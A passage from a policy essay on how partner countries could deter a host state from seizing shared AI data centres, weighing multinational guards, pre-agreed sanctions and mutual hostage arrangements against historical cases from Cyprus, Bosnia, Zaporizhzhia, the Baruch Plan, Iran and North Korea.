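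The peacekeepers prepared to defend the airport. Britain, which had large bases on the island, put more soldiers and armoured vehicles under UN command and flew Phantom fighters to its airfield at Akrotiri. U Thant's successor, Kurt Waldheim, pressed the Turkish government. It assured him that it would not take the airport by force, and the UN still holds the airport.

This case is the most favourable to a multinational guard, but the guard had several advantages that one at a data centre might lack. Reinforcements were a short drive away, on British territory. Turkey was a NATO member facing another NATO member's troops. It could also win the war without the airport, and it knew its enemy would not have the airport either. A host that seized shared AI hardware would be taking its main objective, on its own soil, where it could bring in reinforcements more easily than the guards could.

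Still, the Nicosia case suggests that a modest force can hold a compact site when the attacker wants to avoid a wider war and help is close. A data centre near a partner's border or military base would be easier to guard than one deep inside the host's territory.

### Bosnian Serbs take peacekeepers hostage

Tripwire theory assumes the attacker kills the guards. A careful host would capture them instead, since living prisoners give the guards' governments a reason to hold back.

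In 1995 the UN had lightly armed peacekeepers spread across Bosnia, many in places surrounded by Bosnian Serb forces. On 25 and 26 May NATO aircraft bombed ammunition stores near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters, after the Serbs ignored an order to return heavy weapons. Serb forces then took several hundred peacekeepers and observers hostage, chained some to likely bombing targets and let television crews film them. The bombing stopped, and the Serbs released the last hostages in mid-June. Meanwhile the UN commander in Bosnia told his troops that their own safety came before their mandate.

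The same thing happened on a smaller scale in July, when Serb forces attacked Srebrenica, a UN safe area guarded by a few hundred Dutch soldiers. When NATO aircraft dropped bombs on 11 July, the Serbs threatened to kill the Dutch soldiers they already held, and the Dutch defence minister asked the UN to call off further strikes. Serb forces took the town and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys.

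On 30 August NATO began a bombing campaign that lasted about two weeks, with pauses, and included some 3,500 sorties. By then the UN had pulled soldiers back from exposed positions, and the last British troops had left the surrounded town of Goražde two days earlier. Srebrenica had also shocked Western governments, and they had made it harder for UN officials to veto air strikes. But commanders evidently thought they could not bomb freely until they had moved their own people out of reach.

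Guards can therefore reduce the chance of punishment as well as raise it. Suppose the host puts that chance at 65 per cent without guards, which is just enough to deter it in the running example. If it expects a hundred captives to bring the chance down to 45 per cent, its expected loss falls from 105 to 85, and the guards have made a seizure worthwhile. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but it surely depends on the punishment. Captives are a strong reason not to bomb the building where they are held and a weaker reason not to stop chip deliveries, though a host can threaten its prisoners in response to any punishment.

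The partners can't solve the problem just by choosing guards from countries that would not do the bombing. The Netherlands was a small member of a large alliance, and its objection still influenced the alliance's decision. The partners also can't count on evacuating the guards first, because an evacuation would warn the host that a strike is coming, and the host could block the road to the airport.

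### Inspectors at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, in the first weeks of their 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has kept experts there since September 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026). These unarmed foreign experts arrived about six months too late to deter the seizure, so the case shows only what such staff can do afterwards.

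The IAEA team at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant can report, and it helps the agency broker repairs. On 25 November 2026 the plant lost its last external power line, its 28th such loss of the war. The plant produces no electricity but needs some to cool its fuel, so it ran on diesel generators for eleven days. On 5 December a local ceasefire took effect, the ninth arranged by the IAEA, and crews repaired the connection while an IAEA team watched, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026).

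The IAEA experts at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant have not weakened Russia's control of it, and they depend on Russia to reach it. Russian soldiers and Interior Ministry officers provided security when a new group of experts replaced the old one in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *На Запорожской АЭС прошла очередная ротация экспертов МАГАТЭ* (2026). Plant managers who answer to Moscow have at times kept the experts out of parts of the site.

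Observers who stayed in a seized data centre could be just as useful to the partners, because they could see whether the host had got the chips running, and so how much of the breakout time was left. But the host would have less reason to let them stay. Russia and Ukraine both want to avoid a nuclear accident, and the inspectors help prevent one. A data centre that loses power just stops, so a host would gain little from letting foreigners watch it try to unlock the chips.

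### A guard for a data centre

Few published AI proposals specify multinational guards or permanent foreign staff. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" relies on kill switches and divided model weights to restrain the host, and the American arrangement with G42 relies on a monitoring system. The nearest working precedent is probably American custody of nuclear weapons on allied territory. A design for AI hardware therefore has to start from the cases above.

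A reasonable contingent might be about a hundred people. The 40 observers already described would watch the control room, and 60 armed guards could staff a dozen posts around the clock. The guards could turn away police officers or a few men with a court order, and hold the inner rooms for perhaps an hour. To take the building, the host would then have to send soldiers, and it could no longer pretend that the dispute was about passes or fire safety. Forcing the host to act openly may be the most useful thing a small guard does, because penalties tied to visible acts are the easiest to apply.

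Every partner should contribute guards, and at least one partner should be a country the host fears. The agreement should treat the expulsion of one contingent as the expulsion of all, so that the host can't single one out as Egypt did the Canadians. Contributors would have to promise not to leave early on their own, and some would no doubt break that promise under pressure, but a guard with eight contingents can lose one or two and still work.

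The guards should have orders to disable the hardware before surrendering. Once soldiers enter the building, there is no time to consult eight governments, so the partners have to delegate the decision to the guards. This is risky when the hardware costs billions. A frightened officer could ruin it over a false alarm, or a partner could order its contingent to sabotage a project it had come to dislike. The partners could let any two contingents together order a temporary shutdown, and require more to agree before anyone permanently damages the hardware. The host would then try to prevent the contingents from agreeing, perhaps by arresting a few off-duty guards the night before the seizure.

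The guards should be able to stop the hardware but not restart it. If they carry codes the host needs to restart it, the host has a reason to capture and mistreat them. Guards who can only shut the hardware down are worth less as prisoners once they have done so, although the host could still hold them as protection against an air strike.

A legal right to stay helps, but it will not stop soldiers. The United States keeps its naval base at Guantánamo Bay against the wishes of Cuba's government, under a lease that ends only if both countries agree or the Americans leave. It can ignore Cuba's objections mainly because it is so much stronger. Eight partners with a hundred guards deep inside a large country would not have that advantage.

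The partners might do better to accept that the host can withdraw consent, and to ensure that it loses the hardware if it does. The agreement could let the host expel the guards at 90 days' notice, provided that the hardware is off from the first day and the partners may remove the chips before the last. A host that complied would be left with a building and no chips. If it gave notice and then blocked the removal, the partners would have up to three months' warning, and they could bring most of their people home before deciding on a punishment that might endanger them.

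## Would sanctions agreed in advance deter a host?

Partners can impose sanctions without having anyone at the site, so the host has nobody to expel or capture. But sanctions may also hurt the partners, who have to agree to impose them while the host gives each one reasons to wait. Agreeing on the penalties in advance is meant to spare them that argument. An American delegate proposed this for nuclear plants 80 years ago.

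### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a US plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear plants and spread them around the world, so each would stand on some country's territory. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), named five offences, including seizing a plant that belonged to the authority, that should carry penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible".

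Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but that one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He thought a seizure would leave far too little time for a long debate about punishment.

The UN's rules made such a debate likely. Under its Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if none of its five permanent members objected. The Soviet Union or the United States could therefore seize a plant on its own soil and veto any punishment, or do the same for an ally that had seized one. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for nuclear violations only.

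Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, had chaired the committee whose report Baruch built on, and he thought the change would achieve little. Punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war, and governments would not base a decision to fight on the voting rules.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), reported by telegram. Only the United States had any stocks, and Baruch's plan would have let it keep them until the controls were working. Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), told from the Soviet side, points out that the authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States could count on the majority. The plan went no further, although the commission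 adopted its main principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

The veto may not have been the decisive obstacle. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister may not have thought any agreement possible or desirable. Still, a country that expects to be outvoted has good reason to refuse sanctions it cannot veto. Partners in a data centre have more leverage than Baruch had, because they can withhold chips from a host that refuses.

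### How snapback works

In 2015 diplomats found a way round the veto without abolishing it. Iran had agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which included a snapback rule. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), by an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes the steps:

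1. A country in the deal that believes another is guilty of "significant non-performance" takes its complaint to a joint commission. The dispute procedure lasts up to 35 days.
2. If that fails, the country can notify the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. Any Council member can propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
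4. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

Under snapback, the Council votes on a resolution to continue sanctions relief, so any of its five permanent members can bring the sanctions back with a veto. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, contrast this with the usual procedure, in which all five must support new sanctions or abstain. The sanctions also return if the resolution gets fewer than nine of the Council's 15 votes. Some UN sanctions committees had already used a similar rule, under which a decision takes effect unless everyone rejects it.

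### Snapback against Iran

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran then gradually began to exceed the deal's limits. France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened the dispute procedure in January 2020, but soon extended it indefinitely. They did not notify the Security Council until 28 August 2025, less than two months before the snapback rule was due to expire. By then Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

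Once the three governments had sent their letter, the rule worked as its drafters intended. South Korea, as Council president, put forward the required resolution, which failed on 19 September with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. China and Russia then tried to postpone the deadline by six months and lost by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September. The approaching deadline did get Iran to bargain. On 10 September the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on resuming inspections, but without a timetable, and the Europeans thought the agreement too weak to justify an extension.

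The losing side disputed whether the Europeans had the right to start the process. Russia argued that the Europeans had not completed the dispute procedure, and Iran argued that they had broken their own commitments and so no longer counted as participants. The British delegate replied that the rule required only a notification from a participant, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The United States had caused a similar dispute in 2020 by trying to use snapback two years after leaving the deal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the United States claimed that the resolution gave it a fixed right to do so, but most of the Council disagreed.

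Russia and China have since obstructed the sanctions. The measures, which freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise missile development, are still in force, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). A panel of experts was supposed to monitor compliance, but the Council never approved its members. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it. Russia argued that the meeting had no legal basis because Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Snapback had restored the sanctions without a new vote, but extending the panel's mandate still required one.

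Iran has not returned to the deal's limits. In November 2025 it declared the September agreement with the IAEA void. Inspectors have been unable to check its stock of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since the bombing in June 2025. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). That month Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to the state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*). In late November the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament would pass an exit law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, 2026, *Fars*). Nobody can separate the effect of the UN sanctions from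 that of the war with Israel and the United States that began in February 2026.

Iran exceeded the limits for six years despite the threat of snapback. One reason may be that the automatic process began only after somebody sent a letter, and the Europeans kept putting that off. US sanctions had also taken away much of what Iran would lose under UN sanctions, so L, the additional loss from punishment, was small. And Iran had lost its relief from US sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that it was keeping to the deal, so it had little reason to think compliance would protect it.

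### North Korea leaves the treaty

When North Korea left the NPT, its neighbours and the Security Council had not agreed on a penalty in advance. In late 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of secret work on uranium enrichment, and the United States and its partners stopped sending it fuel oil. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of December and announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had to wait only one more day because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended that notice just before it took effect.

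North Korea then had a reactor and spent fuel that inspectors were no longer monitoring, and it extracted plutonium from the fuel. Ford writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that China kept the Security Council from acting until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Ford handled non-proliferation in the first Trump administration and is harshly critical of China and Russia, but the dates are not in dispute. The first UN sanctions came three years and nine months after the withdrawal. The Council tightened them repeatedly until 2017, but North Korea kept its weapons.

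Like North Korea, a host that seized a data centre would have valuable equipment on its own territory and no inspectors. It would probably need less time than North Korea did. But North Korea owned its reactor and was already poor and isolated, so it had less to lose than most countries that partners would choose as hosts.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left the NPT, later proposed that the Security Council declare in advance that withdrawal by a country caught cheating is a threat to peace. In *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), an NPT Review Conference paper, 39 states including the United States, Russia and China suggested milder measures, with no automatic penalties. Governments would consult, suppliers could ask for their equipment back, and members "should consider" ending further supply. The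 39 states also specified that no earlier declaration could shorten the three months' notice, which would have ruled out North Korea's claim.

Ford blames the lack of progress partly on countries that might want to leave the treaty themselves, such as Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. He also accepts that it is unfair to attach new penalties to a right that members already had when they joined. Partners in shared hardware should expect the same difficulty. In MacAskill's project, half the computing power would be outside the United States, so several founding members would be hosts and might prefer lenient penalties. The best time to agree on penalties is before any chips arrive, when no country has anything to seize and each still wants its share.

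### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) gives a more encouraging account of sanctions. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries that acquired certain bomb-related technology or tested a nuclear device. Miller studied countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and compiled a list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. He found that after these laws, countries that depended heavily on the United States rarely started such programmes. Those that started anyway tended to be isolated, with little to lose, and sanctions mostly failed to stop them. Sanctions therefore look useless if one counts only the cases in which governments imposed them.

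Miller also examined South Korea and Taiwan, which both backed down under American pressure. The finding fits the earlier inequality, because a country that depends on its partners has a large F and a large L.

His evidence is limited because few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, and other things changed in the same decades, including the spread of the NPT and of norms against nuclear weapons. American sanctions were also less automatic in practice than in law. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, but resumed large-scale aid two years later because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. India and Pakistan both tested bombs in 1998 despite the certainty of sanctions, and the United States had lifted most of them by the end of 2001.

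The comparison with AI is weakest on dependence. A nuclear weapon doesn't replace imports, so a country that builds one is still vulnerable to a trade embargo. A host that seizes a powerful AI system may hope the system will make it less dependent on its partners. The countries Miller studied were also deciding whether to begin a programme that would take years, which gave sanctions time to hurt. Penalties have to work faster to deter a host that already has a working data centre.

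### How fast would a chip embargo hurt?

Installed chips keep running after an embargo begins. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded about 220 failures of chips or their memory in 54 days. If every failure had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips in a year at that rate. A host could therefore expect to still have most of its computing power a year after the seizure, and it could repair some machines with parts from dead ones. Pumps, transformers and network equipment may cause more trouble, but a host that planned ahead would have bought spares.

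Engineers can leave much sooner. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China, and within about a week American equipment makers were pulling staff out of Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese chip maker. But the company kept making chips and turned to Chinese suppliers. A data centre is easier to operate than a chip factory, so a host with competent engineers of its own could probably keep one running too.

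A cutoff of new chips would hurt the host more as time passed. If the host had as much computing power as its partners on the day of the seizure, and the partners then doubled theirs every year, the host would have half as much as they did after one year and a quarter after two. It could not easily make the chips itself, because an advanced chip factory takes years to build.

If an AI lab releases a major model every six months, losing half its chips might double that interval and delay its next model by about six months. A host that seized chips would suffer less at first, because it would have just gained hardware. A chip embargo thus slows an AI programme over years but does little in the first few months.

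Sanctions also work only if other suppliers join in. Taiwan, which manufactures most advanced chips, and China, which makes its own, are not among the founders of MacAskill's project. A host with a willing supplier outside the partnership would lose less.

Ending chip deliveries is part of the forfeited cooperation, F, so the partners can't count it again as punishment. The extra loss has to come from wider measures, such as a ban on the host's exports or a freeze on its central bank reserves like the one Western governments imposed on Russia in 2022. A freeze takes effect within days, while an export ban takes effect over months.

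The procedure for imposing sanctions uses up some of the breakout time. In the earlier example, an embargo cost the host 10 a month, and only the four months before the hardware was working counted. Snapback can take 65 days from the first complaint to the first sanction. If the partners copied that timetable, the embargo would cover only the last 55 days of those four months and cost the host about 18. Even if the host thought this embargo was 95 per cent certain, its expected loss would be about 17. With an immediate embargo that it thought only 70 per cent likely, its expected loss would be 28. Adding procedure to make punishment more certain may therefore weaken the deterrent.

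### What AI proposals offer

MacAskill's design includes a trade penalty intended for outsiders. Under this Forethought proposal, a country that trains frontier models without permission would get no share of the profits, no access to the project's AI and no part in AI-related trade. It would also lose the project's promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A similar penalty could apply to a host. But enforcing the agreement is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold 52 per cent. It could therefore block any penalty against itself, which is the kind of veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. Removing the host's vote in its own case would solve this on paper, but the partners might still not dare to penalise it.

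*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. The agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts. No US office is currently responsible for working out these responses. The agenda advises against a rigid public list of penalties and recommends a detailed internal policy with a vaguer public statement, so that the government can respond in proportion to events it did not foresee.

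That advice suits the problem Gekker and colleagues had in mind, hostile action against American assets. Such attacks take many forms, and the government may struggle to prove who was responsible. But a shared data centre is at a known address, and everyone would know who seized it. Partners lose little by stating the exact penalty for seizure, and the host can't later claim to have misunderstood the rule.

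### A draft clause

A clause for the nine-country example might read as follows:

1. The inspectors send the partners a signed report from inside the site every day. If three reports in a row fail to arrive, the procedure starts without anyone having to complain.
2. Three engineers then have four days to decide whether the inspectors can enter every room and count the chips. The nine countries chose these engineers by name when they signed, from countries with no share in the hardware. If the host keeps them out, the answer is no. If an accident has kept the host's own staff out as well, the engineers may add seven days, once.
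3. Unless the answer is yes, penalties begin when the engineers' time runs out. Six of the eight partners can vote to stop them. The host has no vote.
4. The partners immediately stop sending chips and parts, recall their engineers and end software support. The host's share of the project's income goes into an account it cannot use. After another 30 days, the partners also ban the host's main exports.
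5. The penalties end a week after the engineers confirm that the inspectors are back, every chip is accounted for and the locks are intact. The host permanently loses its income for the days it held the site. The clause applies for as long as any shared hardware is on the host's territory.

Starting the procedure automatically avoids both the Europeans' long hesitation over Iran and the argument about who was entitled to complain. The engineers answer a narrow question of fact, which leaves less room for dispute than "significant non-performance" did. Because they are chosen at the start, nobody can later block their appointment, as Russia and China did with the experts on Iran. Without an expiry date, there is no reason to argue about whether the clause is still in force.

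The partners also need domestic laws that order their customs officers and banks to act on the engineers' decision. Ford recommends similar laws for withdrawal from the NPT. Each partner should pass its law before the first chips are delivered and give its leaders no power to waive the penalties, since the American experience with Pakistan shows how tempting a waiver can be. A parliament could still repeal the law, but that would take time and the other partners would see it happening.

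The 30-day gap before the export ban protects everyone from a serious mistake. If a storm cuts the site's communications and the engineers misjudge the cause, the host loses only a few deliveries, which the partners can resume. The gap also gives the host a chance to back down. Without a penalty, however, it could seize the data centre, train a model for two months, and hand the building back. It therefore permanently loses its income for that period, though it may consider that loss worthwhile if it has copied the weights.

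The clause would miss some violations. A host could steal the weights while letting the inspectors count the chips, or it could replace foreign technicians one at a time. The partners would need separate penalties for these, such as the daily fines described earlier.

With the figures used so far, the export ban would begin 37 days after the last report. A host that thought punishment 95 per cent certain would expect to lose as much as it gained only if the hardware stayed locked for about seven and a half months. Starting the ban on the seventh day would reduce that to six and a half months. A host that could break the locks in four months would still seize the hardware, unless its partners could also take something valuable from it in the first few days.

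## Do assets held on each other's territory restrain both sides?

Partners can most quickly take assets from a host if those assets are already on their own territory. If the host owns part of a data centre there, the partners can lock the host out on the day it seizes the data centre they share on its territory. The host has the same hold over them, so the arrangement is one of mutual hostages. American advisers worked out a version of this arrangement for atomic plants three months before Baruch's speech.

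### Atomic plants on every side

Acheson's committee and a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal produced the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Baruch took from it the idea of an international authority that would own the dangerous plants.

The panel did not think this authority could defend a plant against the country around it. A United Nations guard might be desirable, but it would be "little more than a token". The panel relied instead on spreading plants and stockpiles among countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs, so "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage".

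This deterrent does not require anyone to punish a seizure. If one country seizes the plants it hosts, the others take over theirs, and the first country begins an arms race with no lead. The panel added measures to slow that race. The authority would keep stockpiles small and, where practicable, dilute the material so that nobody could quickly make bombs from it. Even after a seizure, a country would need "a year or more" to produce enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. The seizure itself would be a clear warning, and the panel thought it very important that the public could recognise such a warning.

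A balance of this kind deters only if the other countries can use their share in time. Suppose two countries have identical plants, each 12 months from producing a useful number of bombs. If the second takes over its plant a month after the first, it stays a month behind, which probably would not have decided a war in 1946. If it spends ten months on diplomacy first, its plant is of little help. The first country could also shorten its own 12 months by training crews in secret. A country with no plant on its soil gets only the warning that another has been seized. The panel promised security to "the major powers", and smaller countries would have had to rely on them.

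The plan also favored the United States at the start, because all the working plants were American and building others would take years. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that if the scheme broke down during those years, the United States would be "in a favorable position", and Soviet readers could draw the same conclusion.

A planning paper from the 1950s in the State Department's files suggested storing nuclear material somewhere remote instead of relying on equal shares. Any country likely to seize the material would have trouble reaching it, which would give others time to step in before the thief turned it into weapons.

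### Two blocs and two data centres

Each bloc could host some of the other's AI hardware. Suppose West and East each own chips worth 100, and each keeps half at home and half in the other's territory. If West seizes East's chips on its territory, it gains 50. East can then seize West's chips on its own territory, and West loses 50. Both blocs end up with 100, as before, but they have lost their cooperation, which is worth 40 to each on the earlier figures.

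In the earlier inequality, G is 50, F is 40 and L is 50. West holds back if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that East will respond in kind.

If 70 per cent of the hardware were in West and 30 per cent in East, with ownership still equal, West would gain 70 by seizing its site and lose at most 30. East would gain 30 and could lose 70.

| Who seizes first | Gain | Loss if the other responds | Chance of a response needed to deter |
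|---|---|---|---|
| Either bloc, equal sites | 50 | 50 | 20 per cent |
| West, hosting 70 per cent | 70 | 30 | 100 per cent |
| East, hosting 30 per cent | 30 | 70 | none |

With the uneven split, West breaks even by seizing if it is certain that East will respond, so any doubt makes seizure worthwhile. East would hold back even if West never responded, because the lost cooperation alone outweighs the gain. The arrangement restrains the bloc that hosts less, which is probably already the weaker one. If both blocs seize what they host, West ends up with 140 and East with 60.

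If each country's ownership share is the same at every site, a host that seizes the chips on its territory loses more hardware abroad than it gains at home only if it owns a larger share of the total than it hosts. A host that owns half the chips but hosts 70 per cent of them would gain more than it lost. The Carnegie Endowment found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, so if a partnership pooled existing sites, the United States would lose more hardware than it gained from a seizure only if it owned an even larger share than that.

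Under MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would own 52 per cent of the project and host half its computing, which by accident comes close to making seizure unprofitable. If it seized its half and the other founders seized theirs, it would gain 24 per cent of the hardware and lose 26 per cent. But it would lose that much only if all eight other founders acted. If the hosts of half the foreign computing did not, it would lose 13 per cent. The other founders would have less to lose from seizure than to gain. If they divided their ownership and hosting equally, each would own just under 2 per cent and host just over 6 per cent. Countries such as Canada or the Netherlands are instead restrained by the value of staying in the project and the prospect of angering the United States.

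### Why the other side would respond

A bloc that has just lost half its chips has a selfish reason to carry out its threat and seize the other half, unlike a medieval king holding a rival's son hostage. The host should therefore put p, the probability of retaliation, fairly high. The first seizure also leaves the second site untouched. If West seizes the site on its territory, East can still seize the one on its own, so neither has much reason to go first out of fear. In a nuclear war, by contrast, striking first may destroy the other side's weapons, which gives both sides an incentive to hurry.

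That calm depends on the two sites being equally useful. Equal numbers of chips are not enough if West has nearly all the engineers who know how to run them. A site built to answer customers' questions may lack the fast connections needed for training, and a dozen small sites can't easily do the work of one large one. Partners should compare what each side could do with the hardware it holds if the partnership broke down, using only its own staff and spare parts. They should also expand the two sites at the same time, because if West's extension opens a year before East's, the sites will be unbalanced for that year.

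Both sites also need to hold the same model weights, so that a seizure gives neither bloc a model that the other lacks. If the best model runs only in West and each bloc seizes the site on its own territory, West gets that model and East gets only chips.

Even with matched sites, the bloc that seizes first has a head start. If both need four months to break the technical locks and East starts two weeks after West, West leads by two weeks. That lead would matter little at the pace of recent years, when major models have usually come out months apart. But if the seized AI systems speed up research tenfold, two weeks equal about 20 weeks of work at the old pace, and the lead may keep growing. The atomic panel could rely on balance because having one bomb doesn't help much in making the next.

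### Has anyone proposed this?

No published AI proposal seems to have exactly this arrangement, in which rival blocs host each other's computing and each can keep what it hosts if the other cheats. The closest is AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario for a deal between the United States and China by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise it in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two countries would slow AI development for about a decade while continuing to build data centres. American companies could build new ones in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese companies could build theirs in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the other's new data centres without attacking the other's homeland.

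Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that chips would pile up during the slowdown, so a race that resumed after it would go faster than if there had been no deal. Destroying the new chips would return both countries to roughly where they started. Mutual seizure would not, because all the chips would keep running and the two blocs would now be enemies. It protects the balance between them, but Plan A also tries to limit how fast they can race.

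In his July 2026 newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects that deliberately exposing data centres could lead a government to strike first, seize them, or destroy them in a false alarm. He also says the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography, though both governments would have demands of their own. He notes that, by the plan's own analysis, the agreement has a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, so the provisions for a breakdown could easily be needed.

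His worry about striking first seems overstated, because if China destroyed the American site in Mongolia, the United States could still destroy the Chinese site in Canada. The risk of a false alarm is a better objection, since nobody can reverse an explosion, while a bloc that has wrongly locked out its partner can apologise and hand back the passes. Friedman's complaint about third countries also applies to any scheme that puts the hostage in a neutral state, because that state might also want the chips.

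The Gulf deals contain a weaker form of mutual hostage-holding, though nobody seems to have planned it. Under the 2025 framework, the UAE promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates. If the Emirati government seized chips used by Americans in Abu Dhabi, it would therefore put its own investments in the United States at risk. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* warns that leverage will shift as the deals play out over several years. The Emirati assets at risk are also largely financial, and the UAE could sell a stake in a company much more quietly than it could move a building.

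### Shareholders as a safeguard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more corporations develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals of the host country. Each country's holding might be capped at, say, 20 per cent. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and only citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI could hold those with the most votes.

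Foreign investors would have to trust the host country, which Bostrom mostly assumes is the United States, not to confiscate the company once it became immensely valuable. He suggests several ways to make confiscation harder. The company could use the same legal structures that oil and mining firms use in unstable countries, such as holding some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries. The host's leaders could promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell, preferably in laws and treaties. The company could also put many of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

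Bostrom puts the most emphasis on a domestic safeguard. Rich and influential Americans would own shares too, and they would fight a policy that threatened their property. He compares this to multinationals that bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with weak courts.

That should help against a government that wants the whole company. It helps less if the government takes only the foreigners' shares, or lets them keep the shares but denies them the technology. American shareholders might even profit if the foreigners' shares were taken, though they might also fear being next. In either case, the overseas data centres are the more important protection. Washington would again compare what it could take at home with what it would lose abroad.

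Bostrom calls the model "very imperfect". In a preamble to a later version, he describes it as basically the status quo and says he proposes it without a high level of conviction. He accepts that the United States might restrict exports of the most capable AI on security grounds, and that rivals such as China might therefore build their own even if they owned many shares. He thinks AGI companies could be more exposed to nationalisation than arms makers, because they would earn enormous profits and employ few voters. If AI improved very quickly, ordinary regulation would be too slow, and the outcome would depend on who held the key posts. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

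He argues that property law already covers a company, while a new international organisation would have to build trust from nothing. That is a fair point in peacetime. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test of the legal protection of foreign property, and it affected a large amount of such property on both sides.

### Russia's money in the West

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its central bank had about $640 billion in reserves. Western governments could block roughly $300 billion of that, most of which was held in the European Union, mainly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. They announced a freeze within two days.

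The reserves that Russia's central bank held in the West were a large hostage and easy to freeze, but Russia apparently did not expect to lose them. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said in March 2022 that nobody predicting Western sanctions could have imagined the freeze. He had an obvious motive to sound wronged, but the central bank's behaviour fits his account. In the years before the war, it cut the dollar's share of its reserves from over 40 per cent to about 11 per cent but still held about a third in euros. It seems to have been preparing for American sanctions that Europe would not join.

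Western leaders had threatened severe consequences, but they had not publicly said they would freeze the reserves. L was huge, but Moscow probably thought p was small. Nobody can tell whether a clear threat would have changed Vladimir Putin's mind, since he seems to have expected a quick victory and wanted Ukraine very badly. But assets held abroad can hardly deter a leader who doesn't know they are at risk.

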